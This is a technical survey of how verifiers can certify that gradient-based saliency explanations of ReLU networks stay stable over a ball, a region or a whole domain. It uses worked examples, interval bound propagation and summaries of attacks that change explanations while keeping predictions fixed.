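# Certifying that gradient-based explanations are stable: one input, a region, or a whole domain

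## Input gradients as explanations, and what a verifier proves

A gradient-based explanation of a neural network's output gives each input feature a number that measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that feature. A pathologist may use one to see which part of a slide led a classifier to label it malignant, or a bank may use one to see which entries in a loan application led to a refusal. The explanation can change sharply between two nearly identical inputs, even when the prediction stays the same. Researchers therefore try to prove that it changes by at most a threshold δ across some set of inputs. They borrow heavily from existing tools for proving similar statements about predictions.

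### Networks, gradients and saliency maps

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result. Verification research mostly concerns networks in which that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(0, h), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit is "on" when h is positive and "off" otherwise. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

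The input gradient at an input x, written g(x), is the vector of derivatives of one chosen output with respect to each input feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned it into a picture called the saliency map. The paper starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. Near a given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the gradient at the image. A small change therefore moves the score most when it is made to the pixels with the largest derivatives. For a colour image, the map uses the largest absolute derivative over each pixel's colour channels. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

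A small network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use to illustrate verification also shows how such an explanation can jump. It has two inputs, four ReLU units and two output scores:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For positive inputs, y₁ is always positive and y₂ always negative, so the prediction is always class 1. The gradients follow by substitution:

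| Inputs (both positive) | Units that are on | Gradient of y₁ | Gradient of y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 3x₂ | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ | (4, −2) | (−9, 7) |
| x₂ < x₁ < 3x₂ | z₁, z₂, z₃ | (4, −2) | (−8, 4) |
| x₁ < x₂ | z₁, z₃ | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) |

Each row is an activation region, a set of inputs that activate the same ReLU units. Within a region, the network is affine (a linear function plus a constant), so its gradient does not change. The gradient can jump at a border between regions, even between two inputs that are very close together. It does not change at every border. For example, the gradient of y₁ is the same on both sides of the line x₁ = 3x₂.

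The inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) differ by only 0.01 in each feature, and the score y₁ falls only from 1.04 to 1.01 between them. But the gradient of y₁ changes from (4, −2) to (1, 1). At the first input, the saliency map gives x₁ twice the importance of x₂, and raising x₂ lowers the score. At the second, the two features are equally important, and raising x₂ increases the score.

A proof that g(x) hardly changes doesn't show that the gradient is the right explanation, and attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys dozens of ways to divide credit for a prediction among its features. It cites a comparison of six of them in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

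### Same prediction, different explanation

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) credits the first deliberate attack on explanations to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published at AAAI 2019). The attack changes an image step by step in the direction that most alters the saliency map, keeps every pixel within a fixed distance ε of its original value, and accepts only results with the original predicted label. In one case, the saliency map of a correctly classified trailer truck moved to a cloud above the truck. When Ghorbani and colleagues instead shifted every pixel at random by 8 intensity levels up or down in 512 ImageNet photographs, the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average.

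Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. They perturbed a picture of a dog until its explanation resembled that of a cat picture, by minimising the distance to the target explanation plus a penalty for changes in the network's output. In tests on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, every classification stayed the same and the median change in the output was of the order of 0.001.

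Inside an activation region the gradient is constant, so its derivative is zero and an attacker cannot use it to find a perturbation. Both teams therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, to compute the perturbation, and then confirmed that the perturbed image also worked against the original ReLU network.

Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the instability to the network rather than the saliency map. The map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and that sensitivity differs greatly between them. Dombrowski and colleagues analyzed this geometrically. They proved that, for a softplus network, the direction of the gradient changes by at most βC times the distance between two inputs with equal output. The distance is measured along the surface of inputs with that output, C depends on the weights, and β sets how sharply the softplus curve bends.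 As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes too large to be useful, so they proposed computing explanations with a small β. This made manipulation much harder in their tests, but they noted that an attacker who knew of the smoothing could target the smoothed explanation directly.

That last point applies to any defence whose support is a list of failed attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already put the standard plainly for predictions: a strong defence must also hold against future attacks within the stated limits. An attack is a search, and when it fails, a better search may still succeed. Several groups have since trained networks with penalties that make gradients steadier, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) grants that these help in practice but notes that they lack theoretical guarantees. Measured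 gains can also depend on the measurement. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), training on adversarially perturbed inputs typically makes saliency maps more stable when the input changes, yet it can make them less stable under perturbations that preserve the prediction. New attacks also keep arriving: Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, redirected the heatmaps of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, while the predictions held. (Those heatmaps come from similarity scores, not gradients.)

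Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) responded in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* by computing limits on the input gradient that hold for every perturbation of a given size, however it was produced. Such a guarantee is a certificate, and the program that produces it is a verifier.

### What a verifier takes in and what it returns

A verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs, and a property that should hold for every input in X. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the property as a set Y of acceptable outputs, so the verifier must prove that if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y. Usually, X contains every input within ε of a given input, and Y contains the outputs that leave the predicted class unchanged. If ε limits the change in each feature separately, X is a box.

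In the box of all inputs within 0.01 of (0.51, 0.50), x₁ lies between 0.50 and 0.52 and x₂ between 0.49 and 0.51. The simplest way to reason about the network above on all these inputs at once is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each unit, layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.99 and 1.03, so z₁ is on throughout the box. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.01 and 0.03, so z₂ is an unstable neuron, meaning that it is on for some inputs in the box and off for others. Carrying the limits forward gives y₁ between 0.99 and 1.12 and y₂ between −2.24 and −1.98.

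Three properties of this box lead to the three possible results:

- *Proved.* The prediction is class 1 everywhere in the box, because the lower limit of y₁ is above the upper limit of y₂.
- *Refuted.* The claim that y₁ never exceeds 1.05 is false, and the input (0.52, 0.49), where y₁ is 1.10, is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network.
- *Unknown.* The claim that y₁ never exceeds 1.11 is true, since its real maximum is 1.10, but the computed limit of 1.12 is too loose to prove it, and no counterexample exists to be found.

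The limit is loose because interval arithmetic combines the two maxima as if they could occur together, when in fact the sum reaches 1.03 only if x₂ is 0.51 and the difference reaches 0.03 only if x₂ is 0.49. Some verifiers keep track of such dependencies by carrying linear functions of the inputs instead of plain intervals. In this example, that alone lowers the limit to 1.10. In large networks, the limit usually remains loose.

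Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem and bounding each part again. If z₂ is on, y₁ equals 4x₁ − 2x₂, which is at most 1.10 in the box; if z₂ is off, y₁ equals x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1.03. In both cases y₁ stays below 1.11, so the claim holds. A verifier can split on the state of an unstable neuron, as here, or cut the box into smaller boxes. With k unstable neurons, it may have to consider as many as 2ᵏ combinations of states.

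A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Interval limits on their own are sound but incomplete, while branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) point out in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that modern verifiers routinely run under time limits for this reason, so a tool that is complete in theory still returns "unknown" in practice.

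The yearly competition for these tools reflects the same priorities. In 2026, each problem had a timeout, a correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer brought a 150-point penalty (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

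Soundness usually refers to the network as a function over the real numbers, but a deployed network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, and the two can disagree very close to a threshold. The organisers of the 2026 competition dealt with this by rerunning every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment. This makes borderline verdicts reproducible but does not remove the mismatch.

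### From stable predictions to stable gradients

The box above also shows that certifying the prediction does not certify the explanation. The prediction is provably class 1 throughout the box, yet the gradients of y₁ at two of its points, (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), differ by 3 in each component. For any δ below 3, (0.50, 0.51) is a counterexample to the claim that the gradient stays within δ of its value at the centre.

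To prove a claim about gradients, a verifier has to bound the backward computation that produces them as well as the forward one. Some stability properties also compare two inputs that may both vary. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the field's common query language, could not express these properties directly because it assumed one network with one input, so users merged copies of a network into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that allows several applications of the same network in one query.

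The phrase "verified explanation" usually refers to a subset of features for which a verifier has proved that, if their values stay fixed, the prediction stays the same however the other features vary within the allowed range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) computes explanations of this kind. The proof concerns the prediction and doesn't establish that the gradient is stable. In the box above, even the empty subset qualifies because class 1 wins everywhere, but the gradient still takes two different values.

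A gradient describes the network at one input, while a stability certificate covers a chosen set of inputs, which may be a small ball around one input, a fixed region, or every pair of neighbours in a whole domain. Work on other kinds of explanation suggests how much the choice can matter. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small, components that determine which words the model draws on at each position. Earlier researchers had given both heads the same label after studying individual inputs. One head put most attention on the expected word in all 60 test sentences, and the other did so in 36. Zhang and colleagues could certify that this held for every perturbation of the word representations up to 0.0005 in all 60 sentences for the first head, but in only one for the second. Readers of a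 claim that a gradient explanation is stable to within δ likewise need to know which inputs the proof covers.

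## A ball around one input, a fixed region, and every nearby pair in a domain

A stability certificate bounds how much the gradient can differ between pairs of inputs, and its strength depends on which pairs it covers. In the definitions below, ‖v‖ is the largest absolute value among the entries of a vector v, so ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε means that no feature differs by more than ε between x and x′.

- *Ball certificate.* For every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖ ≤ δ. The input x₀ is fixed, and each neighbour is compared with it.
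- *Region certificate.* For every x and x′ in a set T, ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ δ, however far apart x and x′ lie.
- *Domain certificate.* For every x and x′ in a domain D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ δ. Only neighbours count, but they may lie anywhere in D.
- *Target exclusion.* For every x in T, g(x) lies outside a set B of unwanted explanations. This property doesn't compare inputs with each other at all.

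A bank needs a ball certificate to defend the explanation it gave to one applicant. A regulator needs a domain certificate to ensure that no two nearly identical applicants receive different explanations. Target exclusion suits a narrower requirement, for example that gender never ranks among the five most important features.

The region certificate comes from Wicker and colleagues. For each feature i, it requires that the largest and smallest values of the i-th derivative over T differ by at most δᵢ. This is the same as comparing all pairs of inputs in T, except that each feature can have its own threshold. In their experiments T is usually a box around a test input, so they prove a region certificate on a ball.

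The gradient may be undefined at an input where a ReLU unit receives exactly zero. Such inputs have zero total volume, and the statements here do not cover them.

### How the properties imply one another

A region certificate on the ball around x₀ gives a ball certificate with the same δ, because x₀ is one of the inputs in the ball. In the other direction, δ doubles. If x and x′ both lie in the ball, the triangle inequality gives

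‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖ + ‖g(x₀) − g(x′)‖ ≤ 2δ.

The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. The function ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(−x − 0.1) has slope −1 to the left of −0.1, slope 0 in the middle and slope 1 to the right of 0.1. Within 0.2 of the input 0, every slope is within 1 of the slope at the centre, but the slopes at the two ends differ by 2. Anyone comparing two published values of δ should therefore check whether each measures the largest difference from the gradient at the centre or the largest difference between any two gradients in the region.

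A domain certificate is equivalent to a ball certificate with the same ε and δ at every centre x₀ in D, provided each ball is cut off at the edge of D. Both cover the same pairs. The practical difficulty is that D has infinitely many centres. Ball certificates for 10,000 test images don't cover a new image unless it falls inside one of the balls.

A domain certificate also limits how much the gradient can vary over the whole of D, provided that D is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let L be the diameter of D, the largest value of ‖x − x′‖, and let n be L/ε rounded up to a whole number. Divide the line from x to x′ into n equal steps. Each step is at most ε long and has both ends in D, so the gradient changes by at most δ along it, and by at most nδ in total:

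‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ⌈L/ε⌉ δ.

For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, L is 1, so a domain certificate with ε = 0.01 limits the total spread to 100δ. This limit is often far above the true spread, which would reach 100δ only if every step changed the gradient by the full δ in the same direction.

The bound can fail if D is not convex. Suppose that D consists of two pieces separated by a gap wider than ε, and that the gradient is 0 on one piece and 1 on the other. Any two neighbours lie in the same piece, so the domain certificate holds with δ = 0 even though the total spread is 1. This matters when D contains only realistic inputs, since the average of two realistic photographs is rarely realistic.

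A region certificate on D is the strongest of the three stability properties, because it gives a domain certificate for every ε. If ε is at least L, the region and domain certificates are identical.

Target exclusion follows from a ball certificate when g(x₀) is more than δ away from every explanation in B. The converse fails because a gradient can vary widely without ever entering B. Target exclusion is therefore the easiest of the four to prove over a large set. Wicker and colleagues proved it over an entire domain for fully connected networks they had trained for certifiability on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They chose twenty unwanted explanations, each a five-by-five patch of ones near a corner of the image, and counted an explanation as a match if its mean squared difference from the patch was at most 0.04. With pixels between 0 and 1, a box of radius 1.0 around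 any image contains every possible image, and their bounds ruled out a match anywhere in that box. The proof does not show how much the gradient varies from one image to the next.

### Jumps in a ReLU gradient

A function with a single input is enough to show how far apart the ball and domain properties can be. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 2.

The function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and stays there. Its gradient is 0, then 1, then 0 again. The smallest δ for which each property holds follows directly:

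| Property | Inputs | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ball certificate, x₀ = 0.75, ε = 0.2 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0 |
| Ball certificate, x₀ = 0.75, ε = 0.3 | 0.45 to 1.05 | 1 |
| Region certificate | 0.55 to 2 | 0 |
| Region certificate | −1 to 2 | 1 |
| Domain certificate, any ε > 0 | −1 to 2 | 1 |

The ball of radius 0.3 reaches past the kink at 0.5, but the ball of radius 0.2 does not. A smaller ε does not help the domain certificate, because the inputs −0.001 and 0.001 are only 0.002 apart but have gradients 0 and 1. Even closer pairs on either side of the kink between them have the same two gradients.

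Yet almost every ball passes, because with ε = 0.01 the only centres that fail for δ below 1 are those within 0.01 of a kink, which make up 1.3% of the domain. Testing 50 random inputs would have about an even chance of finding no failures.

Target exclusion can also succeed where stability fails. The gradient of f is never negative, so raising x never lowers the score, and this holds over the whole domain. (Simple interval bounds can't confirm it, because they allow slopes from −1 to 1.)

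The same argument applies to any ReLU network. Its activation regions divide the input space into finitely many pieces with flat sides. The gradient is constant on some ball around each input in the interior of a piece. The borders between pieces have zero volume, so almost every input has a ball certificate with δ = 0. But if two pieces touch inside D and their gradients differ by J, inputs on opposite sides of the border can be arbitrarily close and still have gradients that differ by J. The domain certificate therefore fails for every δ below J, whatever the value of ε.

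The bound δ must also cover nearby inputs whose activation regions touch only at a corner. In the two-input network from the previous section, the gradient of y₂ changes by at most 6 in any feature across a single border. But all three activation regions meet at the origin, and inputs near it such as (0.004, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.002) have gradients (−9, 7) and (−2, −2). If D contains all positive inputs, the smallest possible δ is therefore 9. If D instead limits both features to between 0.1 and 1, then for any ε below 0.1 no two neighbours lie on opposite sides of the middle region, and the smallest δ is 6.

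A ball with δ = 0 is of little use unless it is large enough. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give a formula for its radius. Within an activation region, the number z that enters each hidden unit is an affine function of the network's input, so the unit switches on or off at a flat boundary. The Euclidean distance from x₀ to that boundary is |z| at x₀ divided by the length of z's gradient. The smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the radius of a ball on which no unit switches. For a box instead of a ball, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of z's partial derivatives.

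At the input (0.51, 0.50) of the two-input network, the nearest boundary is that of z₂, whose input is x₁ − x₂ = 0.01. The absolute derivatives of x₁ − x₂ sum to 2, so the box has radius 0.01/2 = 0.005, and the gradient of y₁ is constant inside it. The box of radius 0.01 in the previous section crosses the boundary, where the gradient changes by 3.

The formula gives a lower limit on the true radius, because neighbouring regions sometimes have the same gradient. In trained networks the radii are tiny. For an ordinary four-layer network with 98% accuracy on MNIST, Lee and colleagues found a median Euclidean radius of 0.0006 and a maximum of 0.0091 over 10,000 test images. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by one grey level (1/255) moves an image by about 0.11, some 180 times the median radius. Each image also lay in a different linear region. These results show that δ =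 0 is an unrealistic requirement for such a network at any radius of practical interest. They don't measure how large the gradient's jumps are, and many of the jumps may be too small to matter.

A weaker version of the domain property allows a few bad pairs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) defines the "astuteness" of an explanation method as the probability that two inputs drawn at random from the data, given that they lie within r of each other, have explanations that differ by at most λ times the distance between them. For the one-input example with uniformly distributed inputs and r = 0.01, only 0.33% of nearby pairs lie on opposite sides of a kink, so the gradient's astuteness is 0.997 for any λ below 100. The domain certificate for the same function fails for every δ below 1. Astuteness is a sensible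 summary for ordinary users, whose inputs aren't chosen to cause trouble, but an attacker will look for the remaining 0.33% of pairs.

Khan and colleagues also prove that some explanations are stable whenever the prediction is. Their main case is SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the other features. If the prediction changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, SHAP values for d features change by at most 2√d·L per unit. No such theorem can hold for gradients, because the one-input function above never changes faster than its input, yet its gradient jumps. SHAP values are weighted sums of differences between predictions, so they change slowly when the prediction does, whereas a gradient depends on how the prediction changes over an arbitrarily short distance.

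### Smooth activations

If a network has smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, its gradient has no jumps, and a domain certificate is possible for any δ if ε is small enough. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) bound the change in the gradient between two inputs by adding it up along a path between them. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate of change at each point. If the size of this matrix never exceeds H, the gradient changes by at most H times the length of the path. In a convex domain the path can be a straight line of length at most ε, so any δ of at least Hε is enough. With H = 20 and ε = 0.01, δ = 0.2 suffices.

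This calculation uses Euclidean distance. If ε instead limits the change in each feature separately, as in the definitions above, two neighbours with d features can be up to ε√d apart. For a 784-pixel image, this raises the sufficient δ from 0.2 to 5.6.

Softplus with sharpness β has a second derivative of at most β/4. Replacing both ReLU units in the one-input example with softplus therefore gives H = β/4. The table compares the resulting bound with the true largest change in the gradient between inputs at most 0.01 apart:

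| Activation | H | Bound Hε | True largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Softplus, β = 80 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.197 |
| Softplus, β = 800 | 200 | 2 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | none | none | 1 |

For small β the bound is almost exact. At β = 800 it is useless, because the gradient of this function always lies between 0 and 1 and so can't change by more than 1. The true change at that β is also close to that of the ReLU network. Smoothness helps only if the bend is wide compared with ε. A very sharp softplus passes a domain certificate at some tiny radius but fails at the radius the user cares about.

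H is harder to determine in a deep network. Dombrowski and colleagues bound it using only the sizes of the weight matrices and limits on the activation function's first and second derivatives. This bound holds for every input and requires no search, but it is loose. For the one-input example with β = 80, the same kind of calculation gives 57 instead of 20, and each further layer multiplies the bound by another factor. The formula fails for ReLU itself, so they treat the second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike at zero and obtain a bound that depends only on the weights. As expected from the jump argument, this bound doesn't shrink when the two inputs move closer together.

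### What counts as a change

These statements all measure change by the largest difference in any one feature. Other certificates use different measures. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* lists work on the ranking of the top k features, local Lipschitz constants (limits on the rate of change) and several norms. A per-feature ball certificate with threshold δ gives guarantees for most of these measures, though some are weak when the number of features d is large.

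| Measure | Guarantee from a per-feature ball certificate | What the measure ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the difference | At most δ√d | Whether one feature changed a lot or many changed a little |
| Sum of absolute differences | At most δd | The same |
| Sign of one feature | No change if its derivative at x₀ is larger than δ in size | How strong the effect is |
| Top k features by size | No change if the k-th and next largest differ by more than 2δ | Changes that preserve the order |
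| Angle between gradients | Sine of at most δ√d divided by the length of g(x₀), if that is below 1 | The overall size of the gradient |

In the two-input network, the gradient of y₁ changes from (4, −2) to (1, 1). The largest per-feature difference is 3, the Euclidean length of the difference is 4.2, and the sum of absolute differences is 6. The sign of x₂'s effect flips, x₁ is no longer the single most important feature, and the gradient turns by 72 degrees. The change is large by all of these measures, but they often disagree. For example, a change from (0.500, 0.499) to (0.499, 0.500) produces a new top feature even though the gradient hardly moves. Halving every effect, from (4, −2) to (2, −1), leaves the signs, ranking and direction unchanged.

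In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) note an earlier criticism that ranking measures penalise attribution changes unfairly and can make a method look less robust than it is. This is a particular problem for image explanations, because neighbouring pixels often have nearly equal derivatives, so small changes can reorder them. Ranking makes more sense for a loan application with twenty named features, where the applicant will probably be told only the top few. Wicker and colleagues use ranking in their tests on financial data, where an attack succeeds if it moves gender into the five top-ranked features.

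The absolute measures have a different weakness, because they depend on the scale of the output. Multiplying both scores of the two-input network by 10 leaves every prediction the same but raises the smallest valid δ from 3 to 30. As Lee and colleagues point out, a stable gradient can be large or small, so δ is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the gradient. Some researchers therefore divide by that size. Dombrowski and colleagues state their 2019 theorem for gradients scaled to length 1, on the grounds that this leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. For one set of MNIST tests, Wicker and colleagues divide by the length of the original gradient and choose a limit of 2.0 by looking at the resulting pictures.

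The number of features also matters when a change is summed over all of them. Lee and colleagues searched boxes around photographs for the largest change in the gradient of an 18-layer network, measured as a sum of absolute differences. The median over their test images was 1,118, an average of 0.004 for each of the 268,203 input values.

I would report a per-feature δ and the typical size of the gradient's entries, because readers can then work out most of the other guarantees.

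### Should an explanation change where the model does?

All the stability properties treat a changed explanation as a fault. Kiourti and colleagues, like Ghorbani and colleagues before them, object that the network may be at fault, since an accurate explanation should change wherever the network's response does. They propose counting two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the network gives them nearly the same score for the predicted class. They measure the average difference between explanations over such inputs, which they generate with a separate small network for each image.

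As evidence, they compared well-trained networks with deliberately undertrained ones, for example with 99% and 69% accuracy on MNIST. An existing sensitivity measure ranked explanation methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it placed one method last for the well-trained network and fourth for the undertrained one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both networks. They also found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came second for robustness but last for fidelity, which is how well an explanation predicts the effect of removing features. So a method can gain stability by describing the network less accurately.

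The objection is right that the gradient isn't to blame. In the one-input example, the score does stop rising at x = 0.5, and the gradient is correct on both sides. But adding a condition on the output doesn't fix the domain certificate. A ReLU network is continuous, so two inputs on either side of a kink have nearly the same score if they are close enough together. The inputs −0.001 and 0.001 have scores 0 and 0.001, which pass any reasonable test of similarity, but their gradients are 0 and 1. Deliberate attacks can also pass such a test. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues made explanations match targets they chose while holding the network's whole output almost constant. The condition removes pairs only when ε is large enough for the score to change noticeably. And since the proposed measure is an average over generated inputs, it can't rule out a bad pair that the generator never produced.

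Stability is also desirable when nobody is at fault. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026, first posted in August 2025) ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. Before seeing the explanation, the person knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and gives a certain output at x₀. The explanation rules out the functions in that class that would have produced a different explanation. It is informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than the functions that were possible before.

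By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all the person knows is that the model is differentiable, or even that its gradient never exceeds a known size. The proof starts with any function that has the right output at x₀ and any finite sample of other inputs. Almost surely none of them is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. Bending the function inside that ball can make its gradient at x₀ match the explanation without changing its predictions on the sample, so the explanation rules nothing out. The result also holds for any finite number of gradients at different inputs.

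The trick works only if the gradient can change arbitrarily fast, which a stability guarantee rules out. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius r and a number δ such that the gradients at any two inputs in the ball of radius r around x₀ differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. A ReLU network can't satisfy this on a ball that contains a jump in the gradient, because inputs on opposite sides of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount. For ReLU networks, their result therefore covers only balls on which the gradient is constant.

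A ball certificate as defined here, with a fixed limit on the change, is informative too. Adding up the gradient along the line from x₀ to x shows that

f(x) differs from f(x₀) + g(x₀)·(x − x₀) by at most δ times the sum of the absolute changes in the features.

At (0.51, 0.50) in the two-input network, y₁ is 1.04 and its gradient is (4, −2). The linear estimate for (0.50, 0.51) is 0.98. With δ = 3, the true value must lie within 0.06 of that estimate, and it is 1.01. In general, the certificate rules out some behaviour whenever δ is smaller than the slopes the reader had thought possible. Without a certificate, the gradient does not bound the score at any other input.

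A gradient can be informative even when its radius and δ are unknown, if the model is known to come from a simple class. For a linear model, one gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. Günther and colleagues limit their results to tabular data and call informativeness necessary but "by no means sufficient" for a useful explanation.

Their standard is very low, since any ball that a random input has some chance of landing in is enough. The balls around MNIST images, with a median radius of 0.0006, would qualify if the data could fall anywhere in pixel space. But the 10,000 test images all lay in different linear regions, so none fell inside another's constant-gradient ball.

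## Bounding the gradient over a box of inputs

For a network with four ReLU units, one can list every activation region and its gradient. Larger networks have far too many regions for that, so a verifier computes lower and upper bounds on each partial derivative that hold everywhere in a box of inputs. The interval between the bounds may be wider than the true range, but it must contain it.

In a network with n hidden layers, the gradient of one output is a product of matrices:

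g(x) = w · Sₙ(x) · Wₙ · … · S₁(x) · W₁

W₁ to Wₙ are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and w holds the weights that produce the chosen output. Each Sₖ(x) is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the activation functions in layer k. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The weights are constants, so the input affects the gradient only through the slopes, and bounds on the slopes give bounds on the gradient.

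### From input ranges to slopes to gradients

Wicker and colleagues compute these limits in two passes of interval arithmetic. The forward pass gives a range for the number that enters each unit, its pre-activation. The unit's slope is 1 if this range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. If the range contains zero, the unit is unstable and its slope can be anything in [0, 1]. The backward pass then multiplies the weights and slope ranges together, starting from the output.

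Take the gradient of y₁ in the two-input network, over the box of all inputs within 0.01 of (0.51, 0.50). The forward pass gives:

| Unit | Pre-activation | Range | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 0.99 to 1.03 | 1 |
| z₂ | x₁ − x₂ | −0.01 to 0.03 | [0, 1] |
| z₃ | z₁ + 3z₂ | 0.99 to 1.12 | 1 |
| z₄ | −z₁ + 2z₂ | −1.03 to −0.93 | 0 |

Since y₁ = z₃ and z₃ is on, the derivative of y₁ is 1 with respect to z₁ and 3 with respect to z₂. Multiplying the 3 by the slope of z₂ gives [0, 3]. Both inputs reach z₁ with weight 1, but x₂ reaches z₂ with weight −1, so

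∂y₁/∂x₁ = 1 + [0, 3] = [1, 4]
∂y₁/∂x₂ = 1 − [0, 3] = [−2, 1].

The gradients that occur in this box are (4, −2) and (1, 1), so both ranges are exact.

A ReLU slope is either 0 or 1, but allowing everything in between does not widen the bounds on the gradient. Each partial derivative is linear in each slope separately, so its largest and smallest values occur where every slope is 0 or 1.

Wicker and colleagues describe the method for the gradient of a loss, so the backward pass starts from a range instead of a constant. With cross-entropy loss and class 1 as the label, the derivative of the loss with respect to y₂ is the predicted probability of class 2, which lies between 0.034 and 0.049 in this box.

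### Multiplying interval matrices

The backward pass has to multiply matrices whose entries are ranges. Let A have midpoint M and radius P, so that each entry of A lies within the corresponding entry of P from that of M, and let B have midpoint N and radius Q. The lemma that Wicker and colleagues use says that every possible product AB lies, entry by entry, within

|M|Q + P|N| + PQ

of MN. To see why, write A as M + a and B as N + b. The product is MN + Mb + aN + ab, and the three terms of the bound limit the last three terms of this sum.

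The bound is safe but not always tight. For single numbers in [0, 1] and [1, 2], it gives [−0.5, 2], although their product is never negative. The lemma is exact when one range is centred on zero and the other is not, and loose in most other cases. The paper instead describes it as exact except in that case. For two ranges with midpoints m and n and radii p and q, one limit is always exact and the other is too far out by twice the smallest of |m|q, p|n| and pq.

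This looseness disappears if one of the matrices is constant, as the weights are when only the input varies. The looseness matters for a second kind of certificate in the same paper, which allows each weight to change by up to a given percentage.

When two ranges are multiplied, the exact limits of the result are the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points. The backward pass computes these limits for each unit of a layer and sums them over the units. This description is safer to implement than the formulas printed in the paper, which contain several errors. They assign the maximum to the lower limit and the minimum to the upper one, use an element-by-element product where a sum over units is needed, and list the wrong four products. For the ranges [1, 2] and [3, 4], the listed products are 2, 6, 4 and 3, but the true maximum is 8, so a program that used the list could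 certify false claims.

The whole computation takes about as much work as four ordinary forward passes. This is expected with constant weights, since the forward and backward passes each need one multiplication for the midpoints and another for the radii.

### What the method assumes

Wicker and colleagues assume that the input set is a box and that every layer is an affine map (fully connected or convolutional) followed by a monotonic activation function. Because the function is monotonic, the ends of its input range give the ends of its output range. A function with a few peaks and troughs also works if the verifier treats each rising or falling piece separately.

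The activation function's slope needs its own range, and it can rise and fall even when the function only rises. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) give the formulas for the common cases in their paper on *RecurJac*, an earlier algorithm for bounding derivatives. A sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25, so for pre-activations between −1 and 2 the slope lies between 0.105 (its value at 2) and 0.25.

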